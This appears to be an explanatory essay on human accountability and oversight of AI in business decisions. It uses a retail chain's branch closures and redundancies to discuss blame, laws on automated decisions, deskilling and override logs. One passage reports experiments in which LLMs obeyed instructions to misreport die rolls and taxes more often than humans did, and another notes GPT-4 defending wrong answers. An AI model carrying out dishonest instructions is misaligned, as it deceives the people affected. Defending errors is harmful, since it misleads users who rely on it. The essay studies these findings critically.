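Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant made real mistakes in 1979, but they were blamed out of proportion to the control they had. They shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers reported human error. Yet the control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water in a crucial tank, and management had ignored repeated trouble with the filters.

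Elish also describes a case where the manufacturer was blamed instead. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and investigators had spent months tracing it to the software before the press took up the story. Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how common moral crumple zones are, and she writes about public blame rather than legal liability.

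The chain could easily create one. Suppose the directors name the area manager as "accountable for AI-assisted closures", and a closure turns out badly. She didn't choose the 0.40 threshold, the branch records or the ten branches the model selected for review. Naming her would make the arrangement look responsible while hiding the people who made those choices. Before naming anyone, the directors should check whether that person could have changed each thing they will answer for.

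### Vague instructions and dishonest results

People who delegate to a machine can also distance themselves from how it gets results. A director who tells an AI agent to "keep the cost of this closure down" never has to decide whether the agent should mislead the landlord.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a standard test of honesty. All participants saw the same ten die rolls, which added up to 35, and earned one cent for every point reported, so cheating could gain them at most 25 cents. Some reported the rolls personally, while others delegated the reporting to a simple program in one of three ways.

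| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| Picked example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The rates were almost the same in a second study, where people could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by plausible deniability. To cheat by writing rules, someone has to tell the program to report a six when the die shows a one. Someone who turns the dial towards profit never specifies a false report and can avoid thinking of the choice as lying.

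Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been honest about 14% of the time, close to the 15% observed. Some participants may have seen a middle setting as a reasonable compromise rather than a request to cheat. That would still be a concern for firms, because managers also set targets that balance profit against other aims without asking what the software will do to meet them.

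In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or an LLM. In the die-roll task, they did not clearly ask for more cheating from the LLM than from the human. But LLMs obeyed more of the instructions to cheat fully, about 60% in a tax task and 95% in the die-roll task, compared with about 25% to 40% for human agents, who lost money by refusing. An explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions, reduced cheating more than a general reminder about fairness did. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are long out of date, and current ones may refuse more often, but the dial results don't depend on any LLM.

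An employee might refuse an improper order, and the chain could lose that safeguard by giving the job to an agent. The director should therefore specify methods as well as the goal, for example by telling the agent to say nothing false to the landlord and to give staff their full three months' notice. The director should also answer for the methods the agent uses, including any the instructions left open.

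### Calling the software an employee

Some firms now give AI agents names, job titles and a place on the organisation chart. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its chart. They then gave managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. They told some managers that an AI tool had written the drafts, others that "ALEX-3", an AI employee they supervised, had written them, and the rest that Alex, a human employee, had.

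Labelling the AI an employee rather than a tool made no significant difference to any main outcome across the 813 managers in the analysis, but it did among those whose firms already had AI agents on the organisation chart. These managers' accuracy score, which rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms, was 0.44 with the tool label and about 0.07 (16%) lower with the employee label. Their requests for a second review rose from 50% to about 72%, although unnecessary requests cost them money. They also assigned themselves about 42% of the accountability for the documents instead of 51%, and assigned more to the AI. Accuracy did not fall in this way when managers thought a person had written the drafts.

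The July 2026 version of the paper keeps the 16% figure, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. The result still comes from a small group. If 23% of the 813 came from firms with AI on the chart, each version of the experiment had only about 60 of them. The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Managers read that they had "recently started using" the AI tool, but that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. People may reasonably check a new tool more carefully than an established colleague, so the label might not explain the whole difference.

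The way managers talk about AI agents suggests how responsibility shifts from people to the agents. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, quotes a manager whose firm has an agent called Kevin, and who describes errors there as "Kevin made a mistake". This wording leaves out whoever deployed Kevin, and Kevin can't be disciplined. Matthew Kropp, who worked on the study, told Fortune (2026) that "some human person has to be responsible for that process". Emma Wiles recommends giving every agent a human owner who answers for its mistakes.

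### Who may decide what

The chain can't give every decision the same scrutiny. People Managing People recommends sorting decisions by how hard they are to undo, using Amazon's distinction between one-way and two-way doors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, makes a similar point about risk. Its checklist on human intervention, EDPS (2026), accepts lighter oversight where a system poses less risk to people. The chain might divide its decisions like this:

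| Decision | If it goes wrong | Who authorises it |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering soap | The chain orders less next week | The supply manager approves the ordering policy, and software places the orders |
| Trying shorter opening hours | The branch restores the old hours, with some annoyed customers | The area manager |
| Giving up a lease | The chain may never get the site back | The operations director, by name, with the board's consent |

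Losses from small, reversible decisions can still add up. If the software overspends by 5 on each of 3,000 orders a week, the chain loses 780,000 a year, more than it risks on the branch. A weekly check would limit the loss to about 15,000. The supply manager should therefore answer for the policy and the checks on it, even though nobody approves individual orders.

Several people contribute to a closure decision. Guy Pearce, a consultant quoted in *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), warns that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability". The chain can avoid this by making one person responsible for each question. The analyst answers for the forecast and its stated limits, the area manager for the local facts, and the operations director for the decision to close. The director need not understand every calculation in the model, but she must be able to explain why the chain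 relied on it.

The final paper should state what would reverse its recommendation. Here it might read: "Close, unless the bridge repairs caused much of the fall in sales. The area manager thinks they did." The area manager should write her own dissent, and the analyst should check the finished paper against the original note. Including every doubt would make the paper unreadable, so a caveat belongs on the first page only if it could move the forecast across the threshold. One that might lower the forecast from 0.35 to 0.30 can go in an appendix. Before signing, the director should be able to say what would change her mind.

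She also needs time and the power to refuse. Fox Rothschild (2025), summarising the EDPS's advice, lists the ability to act "without fear of repercussions" among the conditions for real oversight. The chain could make inaction safe by keeping the lease if nobody approves the closure by the deadline. It should also limit how many decisions reach one person. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) states that designers need to establish how many AI agents a human expert can reliably oversee, and the same question applies to a director with thirty approvals waiting.

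### The cost of delay

Some management writers think firms ask people to approve too much. People Managing People cites Jurgen Appelo, who calls it a trap to make every process wait for a person. He is right about stock orders. Approving 3,000 orders a week at one minute each would take 50 hours and probably catch very few mistakes. Because the supply manager approves the ordering policy, nobody needs to approve each order.

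Closures are rare enough for the chain to examine each one properly, but delay costs money. Learning whether the bridge caused the fall in sales is worth 25,000, so if waiting costs 4,000 a week, the directors can justify waiting about six weeks for a clear answer, and less if the answer is likely to be doubtful.

Sometimes they can't wait. If the landlord offers 30,000 to have the site back, provided the chain agrees by Friday, closing now is worth slightly more than waiting. The caveat still belongs in the paper, because a director who had seen the branch full on the one weekend when the bridge was open might put the chance of recovery at 0.45 and turn the offer down, since keeping the branch would then be worth 50,000.

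## Meeting legal requirements for human involvement

Closing the branch and choosing which staff lose their jobs fall under different laws. The directors answer for the closure under company law. Laws on automated decisions about individuals don't cover the forecast of 0.35, because it describes the branch, but they apply when software scores or ranks people.

Suppose the chain closes the branch and puts its 12 staff in a pool with 28 others from two nearby shops. That leaves 28 jobs for 40 people. Software ranks all 40 by sales per hour, appraisal scores and days of sick leave. A manager opens the list and, two minutes later, approves the dismissal of the bottom 12. Whether the law treats this as a human decision depends on where the shops are.

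### Directors who rely on AI

In the UK, the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgement and to use reasonable care, skill and diligence. They may take advice and delegate work, but after one trader's losses destroyed Barings bank in 1995, the High Court in London held that directors must still supervise what they delegate. A director who questions the analyst about the bridge repairs and then accepts the model's recommendation has used her own judgement, but she probably hasn't if she approves whatever the model recommends, even if the recommendation is good.

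Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers and employees. It also protects reliance on advice from any "other person" whom the company chose with reasonable care, if the director reasonably believes the matter is within that person's expertise. Software isn't a person in law, so a director who acts on a chatbot's answer would struggle to claim this protection. She would have a better claim if a company analyst checked an AI model's forecast and presented it in a report, because the analyst is an employee.

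Even a report from a qualified person protects directors only if they pay attention to it. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting. They had heard a 20-minute presentation and not read the agreement. The court wrote that the law protects "good faith, not blind, reliance". Delaware has since let companies exempt directors from damages for this kind of carelessness, so the case is a better guide to proper conduct than to what a careless director would owe.

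Australia's Corporations Act presumes that a director reasonably relied on advice if it came from someone such as an employee or a professional adviser and the director assessed it independently. Here too, advice straight from software fits the wording badly. In each country, directors are safer when a qualified person vouches for the software's output and they have questioned that person.

### What is in force

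The laws on decisions about individuals are at different stages, and they give the human reviewer different roles.

| Law | Position in early December 2026 | Effect of human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | In force since 2018 | A real human decision falls outside the rule |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | Its rules on automated decisions have applied since February 2026 | A real human decision falls outside the rules |
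| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (EU) | Apply to employment systems from 2 December 2027 | Human oversight is itself a duty |
| California's privacy rules | Duties on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027 | A real human decision falls outside the rules |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | The law also covers advice to people, and staff can request a human review |

### When a decision counts as automated

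Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

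A firm can't avoid Article 22 by having someone just click "approve". Guidelines that EU data protection regulators adopted in 2018 require oversight by someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic.

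In the SCHUFA case, a bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency explained its method only in general terms and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, people could be left without an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency, which could, would have no duty to.

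If the chain bought its staff rankings from an outside supplier and its managers nearly always followed them, the supplier could therefore legally count as the decision-maker. The ruling's reach is less clear when a firm produces the ranking itself. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal, so how often managers follow their software may become evidence against their firm. That would be a crude measure, since managers who carefully check a good ranking will also often agree with it.

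The UK has moved away from the EU's approach. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The Act doesn't list what makes involvement meaningful, but ministers can make regulations about it. In a larger change, firms may now make most significant decisions automatically, but they must tell the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Strict limits remain on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

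### What the AI Act will add

The EU's AI Act treats software for hiring, promoting, dismissing or evaluating workers as high-risk. Article 14 requires the makers of this software to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the software's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

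Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor how the system works and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives about the system before starting to use it.

None of this binds the chain yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment published in July, postponed the rules for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that one of the requested standards had appeared by then. Systems on the market before the new date will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private employer could therefore keep using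 a ranking tool from 2026 for years without Articles 14 and 26 applying, though the GDPR would still apply.

### California and Colorado

California's rules cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) sets out the three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must understand the output well enough to use it, examine it along with anything else relevant to the case, and have the authority to decide differently. If any condition is not met, the firm must give notice before using the software and explain on request how it works. In most cases it must also offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. The rules apply only to businesses with annual revenue above about $28 million or large-scale dealings in personal data, so most small firms are exempt.

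Colorado has replaced its 2024 AI law, which never took effect. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers software that "materially influences" important decisions about people, including employees. Software that ranks or recommends can meet this test even if a person makes the decision. If the decision goes against an employee, the firm has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in it. The employee can then request a human review, which the firm must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

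The law defines meaningful human review in unusually specific terms. The reviewer must have training, the power to override the decision, and enough information to understand the software's limits and the main factors behind its output. They must also consider the available primary evidence and not default to the software's output.

Colorado's attorney general has to write detailed rules by 1 January. The Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require notices to describe the human reviewer's role as well as the software's. A firm that couldn't explain how the software had influenced the decision would be breaking the law.

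In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects to parts of a revised draft on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, including a presumption that software materially influenced a decision. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the presumption in the proposed rules applies when a decision-maker has seen a ranking and the outcome matches it, unless the company can show otherwise. The revised draft, from 6 October, kept the January start. The attorney general promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this promise doesn't bind anyone later, and he wants companies to have at least another year. The start could also be delayed because, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026), it depends on the attorney general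 finishing the rules in time. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) mentions another possible cause of delay, a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI.

Colorado exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review. This exemption is a weak point because summaries easily lose caveats. If an LLM summarised an employee's file and left out the reason for a bad year, the omission could affect her job as much as a low ranking would, yet the tool might still be exempt.

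### A redundancy list approved in two minutes

The tests for real involvement overlap a good deal. The UK is missing from this table because its Act has no such list.

| Source of the test | Understanding the output | Authority to change the decision | Considering other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulators' guidelines on the GDPR | Competence to change the decision | Required | All the relevant data |
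| AI Act | Competence, training and the ability to interpret the output | Required | No explicit requirement |
| California | Knowledge of how to interpret and use it | Required | Any other relevant information |
| Colorado | Training, and knowledge of its limits and main factors | Required | Available primary evidence |

Suppose the manager who approved the list had taken a course on the software and had full power to change the ranking. She would meet the requirement for authority, and perhaps the one for understanding. But she spent only two minutes on the list, which is three seconds for each of the 40 people, or ten seconds for each of the 12 who lose their jobs. She opened no personnel files. One woman was in the bottom 12 only because she had taken 30 days off for an operation, and the manager couldn't have known this from the list. She therefore fails any version of the test that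 requires her to consider other information.

In the EU, the dismissals would probably count as solely automated, so the chain would need one of the exceptions in Article 22. It could hardly argue that automation was necessary when a manager could have read the files in a day. Regulators also doubt that employees can freely consent to something their employer wants. Sick leave records are health data, which makes the conditions stricter, so the dismissals would probably breach Article 22.

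In the UK, the decision would probably be solely automated too, but the result depends more on the data. If the ranking used only sales and appraisals, the chain could go ahead as long as it provided the safeguards. With sick leave included, the limits on health data apply and the chain would probably be breaking the law. (Ordinary employment law on unfair dismissal and discrimination applies in either case.)

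From January, the same two-minute approval in California would bring the software under the state's rules, which include notices and appeals. In Colorado the software would almost certainly be covered anyway, because it ranked the staff and the manager followed the ranking. The chain would owe each of the 12 an explanation, and if any of them requested a review, the chain couldn't count the two-minute approval as the review.

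The AI Act may be easier to satisfy in this respect. Articles 14 and 26 require a system that people can oversee and people who are able to oversee it, but they set no minimum time for a review and don't expressly require someone to check every ranking. An employer who had trained the manager and given her authority might formally comply. But her lawyer, or a dismissed employee's lawyer, could argue that the "necessary support" in Article 26 includes enough time.

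For a proper review, the manager should read the files of the 12 people selected and of perhaps six ranked just above them, since removing one name from the list puts another on it. At 20 minutes each, the 18 files would take six hours. She might still approve all 12 names, but a record of what she read and why she agreed would distinguish this from the two-minute approval. An LLM could write 12 plausible reasons in a minute, so the record is convincing only if it includes facts that weren't in the ranking.

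### Whether people can do what the rules expect

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argues that rules like these wrongly assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. He found that most of the evidence suggests they can't. People struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and explanations and training don't reliably help. The puzzle experiments described earlier, in which people followed about 80% of a chatbot's wrong answers, support this. If the manager did no better with three unfair selections, she would overturn fewer than one on average.

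Green's second complaint is that such rules do harm by making bad software look acceptable. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will check it, then blame that person for the errors, much as in a moral crumple zone. The laws that exempt real human decisions give firms another reason to add a reviewer, whether or not the reviewer catches errors. Green wrote about governments, but employers have the same incentive.

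A regulator could reply that human oversight is only one of several protections. The AI Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control data quality and reach a suitable level of accuracy. This reply is fair for the AI Act but weaker for California's rules on automated decisions, because most of their protections no longer apply once a person is involved.

Contesting a decision also differs from checking a machine's output because the person affected can give the reviewer facts the software lacked. The woman who had an operation, for example, can explain her absence. Much of the research on oversight covers people who see a case and a recommendation but never hear from the person affected, so it provides little evidence about appeals. However, appeals help only those who make them, often after they have lost the job.

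Regulators could also improve the rules by addressing overseers' working conditions. In the puzzle experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had a bonus and feedback. Requiring overseers to be aware of automation bias, as the AI Act will, seems less promising, because someone can know about the bias and still miss an error.

Green's proposal is stricter. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it. Public approval doesn't suit a retailer's staffing software, but a regulator could demand the evidence. The chain might give its managers 20 old redundancy files in which the ranking is known to be wrong about five people, and count how many of the five they find. If they find only one, the chain should fix the ranking or stop using it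 for dismissals, since more signatures won't protect people when managers miss the errors.

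## Keeping managers' skill and checking the arrangement over time

An arrangement that passed its first test can get worse without anyone deciding to change it. A manager who finds four of the five unfair selections in old redundancy files this year may find only two next year, after approving many good rankings and having little reason to open a file. By then, junior managers who have never ranked anyone without the software may have joined, and the shops may have changed since analysts built it.

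### Three ways of working with GPT-4

How much practice people lose depends on how they use AI. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Everyone received the same interview notes and business data, and had to tell a fictional company's CEO which of its three brands to invest in. They could use a platform built on GPT-4 however they liked, and the researchers grouped them by how they used it.

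| Style | Share | How they worked | What they learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborg | 60% | Went back and forth with the model on every part of the task | How to work with AI |
| Centaur | 14% | Did the analysis themselves and asked for specific help | More about business analysis |
| Self-automator | 27% | Handed over nearly the whole task | Neither |

*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a centaur who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel. Among the self-automators, 44% left the model's answer unchanged. Centaurs recommended the right brand most often. Cyborgs wrote memos as persuasive as the centaurs', but some asked GPT-4 to check a wrong answer and believed it when it defended that answer.

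The consultants chose their own styles, so centaurs may have been more accurate because strong analysts prefer to do their own analysis. Only about 34 consultants were centaurs. The evidence on learning is even weaker, because Walsh, in *3 ways to use AI*, describes follow-up interviews but no later test of the consultants' skills.

The accuracy ranking depends on GPT-4, because centaurs did well partly by avoiding its mistakes. If a current model picked the right brand every time, self-automators would be right too. The share of people working in each way may also have changed, since AI agents make it easier to hand over a whole task. The finding about practice depends much less on the model, because someone who pastes in a case and forwards the answer hasn't practised analysing it, however good the answer is.

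### Measured loss of skill

The measured evidence comes from other occupations, mainly medicine. The best-known study followed 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. After they began using AI on some days, their rate on days without it fell to 22.4%, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) list the objections in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking.

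Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. This does not rule out a loss, because the 95% interval includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegians had also stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once people work without AI again.

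The example closest to management is a 2018 study, described in Scientific American, of accountants who had used an automated system without AI for more than a decade. By the time they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Randomised experiments have found effects on unaided performance within minutes, though on simple tasks. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave online participants fraction problems, some with GPT-5 available, then took the AI away for the last three. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, people who had used AI solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the others. Those who had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose what to ask for, so the difference between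 answers and hints is only suggestive, but a logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) had a similar result. Later performance depended more on how much people had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

### Juniors who never learn

Trainees who use AI may never acquire skills that an experienced manager can lose. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 software engineers complete a task with an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on finding errors in code, a skill needed to supervise an AI. The quiz didn't test what the engineers remembered months later. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* adds that high scorers in the AI group had asked the assistant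 to explain concepts or its code, while low scorers had it do the work.

People can also learn from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI performed better afterwards. The study had only six endoscopists and relied on past records, but the result is plausible because software that marks a growth on the screen shows a beginner what to look for.

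A firm's ordinary records won't show which of these is happening. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that company data mostly capture people using skills they already have. At the retail chain, a trainee and a veteran could each use an LLM to write equally good papers on a branch. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site, makes the same point about programmers. Its results suggest that contests where AI is banned help show which users have learned and which have only produced work. The chain could ask its trainees to assess a branch from the raw accounts, without an LLM, once or twice a year.

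### Less effort with better software

People may also stop checking while they still know how to. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this as a sensible choice. Suppose a recruiter values a right decision at 1 point, and checking a CV properly takes effort worth 0.2 points but always reveals the answer. If the software is right 75% of the time, accepting its advice is worth 0.75 points on average and checking is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so she checks every CV and makes no mistakes. If the software is right 85% of the time, accepting is worth 0.85, so she stops checking and 15% of her decisions are wrong. The more accurate software leaves her better off, but her employer gets worse decisions.

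Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged whether 44 candidates were good enough at maths to interview. He built the applications from an international skills survey, so he knew every candidate's maths score. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one of three AI tools, and told those with a tool how accurate it was. The table gives his estimates for the last 32 applications.

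| AI | Advice followed | Decisions right | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Nearly perfect | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

The difference in time is clear, but the evidence for a difference in accuracy between the two imperfect tools is weak. The accuracy difference could easily be chance on yes-or-no decisions (p ≈ 0.5) and is borderline on a score that also counts how confident recruiters were (p ≈ 0.05). The 53% is also puzzling, because recruiters who rejected nearly half of the advice would have had to catch more than 90% of that tool's mistakes to get 75% right.

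Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, instead concludes from the same figures that people should be taken out of such simple predictions altogether, because the 85% tool working alone would have beaten the recruiters who used it by about 11 points. He also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, partly because the descriptions of the two tools differed in tone as well as in the percentage. Whether or not it replicates, the experiment is a poor reason to buy less accurate software to keep staff attentive.

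### When conditions drift

A model can get worse without changing at all. The chain's statistical model learned from branches that faced certain competitors and shopping habits. If more people now work from home, suburban branches may recover more often than they used to. Suppose that branches with a forecast of 0.35 now have a true chance of 0.50. Keeping one open is worth

0.50 × 600,000 − 0.50 × 400,000 = 100,000

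but the chain closes it, because 0.35 is below the threshold of 0.40. The closures also hide the problem, since nobody sees those branches recover.

Results from the branches that stay open can show that the model's forecasts may be wrong. If 20 of these branches had forecast chances of recovery near 0.60, about 12 should recover. If the forecasts were right and the branches' fortunes were independent, 17 or more would recover less than 2% of the time. But their fortunes aren't entirely independent, because a good year helps them all, so analysts should look at more than one year before they rebuild the model.

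People who use a model every day may not notice that it works badly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a model already in clinical use for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When researchers tested it independently, it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model may have been poor from the start rather than getting worse over time, but either way routine use had not exposed the fault.

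### Which skills a firm can let go

Some loss of skill does no harm. Few firms would want managers to go back to working out stock orders by judgement. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. They also cite an analysis of over 400,000 older adults in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though this may be because people with healthy minds use more technology. In the interviews for *Skill Development, Maintenance, Erosion, and Revaluation*, some office workers thought certain skills now mattered less because they could delegate them, while other skills mattered more.

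Margondai and colleagues hypothesise that generative AI may differ from a calculator because it can take over someone's reasoning rather than just a step in it. Research on pilots gives a more useful warning. Automation left their manual flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. A firm that only checks whether people can still perform routine steps could miss a more important loss of diagnostic and decision-making skill.

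The chain could ask three questions about any skill it is thinking of letting go:

1. **Could managers tell that the machine had failed without this skill?** An empty shelf reveals a bad stock order within days, but a bad closure forecast may never come to light.
2. **Could the chain get the skill back before a failure did much damage?** It can hire a bookkeeper in weeks. Knowing which towns lose their summer trade takes years.
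3. **Do people need it to learn something else?** Drafting a board paper may be dull, but it may also be how trainees learn to read a branch's accounts.

Calculating order quantities and formatting reports both pass all three. Judging a branch's prospects fails the first two, so managers should keep practising it even if the model usually does it better.

### What an override log can show

Many firms record the final decision but not the disagreement that led to it. People Managing People recommends logging each override, what the person saw at the time and what happened next. The chain should add the model's version, the manager's own earlier forecast and her reason. If the log is empty after six months, either the model made no mistake that a manager could have caught or the managers aren't using their authority to override it. High agreement is also ambiguous. Spanish police use software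 called VioGén to score the risk of repeated domestic violence, and they follow its recommendations 95% of the time. This could mean that the software is good or that officers have stopped judging for themselves.

Judging overrides by their success rate takes more data than most managers expect. The area manager was right in 6 of her 15 overrides, or 40%. Yes-or-no overrides must be right more than 50% of the time to do more good than harm when all mistakes are equally serious. But the 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 16% to 68%. At a true rate of 16%, she would get 6 or more right about 2.5% of the time, and at 68% she would get 6 or fewer right about as often. Because the interval includes 50%, 15 overrides are too few to tell yet whether hers help or harm.

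To have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 40% from 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chain would need

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6))² / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 194

overrides, or roughly 200. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. At 15 overrides per 100 reviews, that means about 1,300 reviews. A chain that reviewed 60 branches once a year would wait more than 20 years.

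Very bad overriding shows up much sooner. If only 20% of her overrides were right, about 20 cases would be enough to detect the problem. The chain can also pool its managers' overrides to learn whether overriding helps in general, but not whether one manager is good at it.

Sorting overrides by reason leaves fewer in each group, so the success rates are less certain. The manager was right in four of the five overrides based on a fact the model lacked and two of the ten based on a general feeling, but the confidence intervals are 28% to 99% and 3% to 56%, and both include 50%. The reasons are still worth reading because they show analysts what the model is missing.

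Managers using an LLM also disagree with it mid-conversation. Candelon and colleagues point out that acceptance figures don't distinguish a cyborg who argues with the model and then accepts a better draft from a self-automator who accepts a draft without reading it. The chain would learn more from a manager's first prompt and her final version.

### Planted errors and unaided cases

A firm can test managers' attention without waiting for results by putting known errors into their work. The chain might give a manager a forecast based on last year's rent, or on another branch's sales. A careful reader should be able to catch the error, since nobody is at fault when a sound forecast turns out wrong. Training doesn't replace this test. Sánchez reviews a trial in which doctors who had been taught about AI's limits still followed its wrong advice.

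Suppose ten area managers each get two planted errors a year and together catch 15 of the 20. The 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 51% to 91%, which is wide but rules out their catching nearly everything. Planting many more errors would change what the chain is measuring, because managers who meet errors constantly will trust the software less. Managers should know that the chain plants errors, but not where, and someone must correct each error before anybody acts on it.

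The chain should also have managers decide some cases before they see any AI output. On the earlier figures, the area manager got 70 of 100 branches right alone and 77 with the model, so six unaided reviews a year would lead to about one extra mistake every two or three years. She could avoid these extra mistakes by looking at the model's forecast after committing to her own, though she may try less hard if she knows she will see it.

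Working some days without AI may not be enough to preserve a skill, since the Polish endoscopists did this and still found fewer growths. How people use AI the rest of the time probably matters too. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people handed less of their work to an LLM when feedback prompted them to think about how they were using it.

### Learning about the option nobody took

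The chain doesn't find out whether a closed branch would have recovered, which was already a problem in its first test. Similarly, an employer doesn't see how a rejected candidate would have done. This also skews the override log. If 9 of the area manager's 15 overrides kept a branch open and the other 6 closed one, only the 9 would have a known result. If 4 of those 9 were right, the interval would widen to between 14% and 79%.

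The chain could again pick a few branches near the threshold at random and keep them open. At a forecast of 0.38, keeping a branch open loses an expected 20,000, so keeping five open would cost an expected 100,000. That may be worth paying if the chain expects to use the same rule for dozens of closure decisions.

The chain can also gather evidence more cheaply. If chance determines which area manager reviews a branch, it can compare strict reviewers with lenient ones, because the lenient ones will keep some branches that the strict ones would have closed. It can ask the landlord for a six-month extension and watch the sales. It can also see how the next shop on the site does, although a different business may succeed where the chain would have failed. For a one-off decision such as the repair workshop, it may only be able to write down in advance what each side expects to see after three,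 six and twelve months.

### Dates for reassigning the decision

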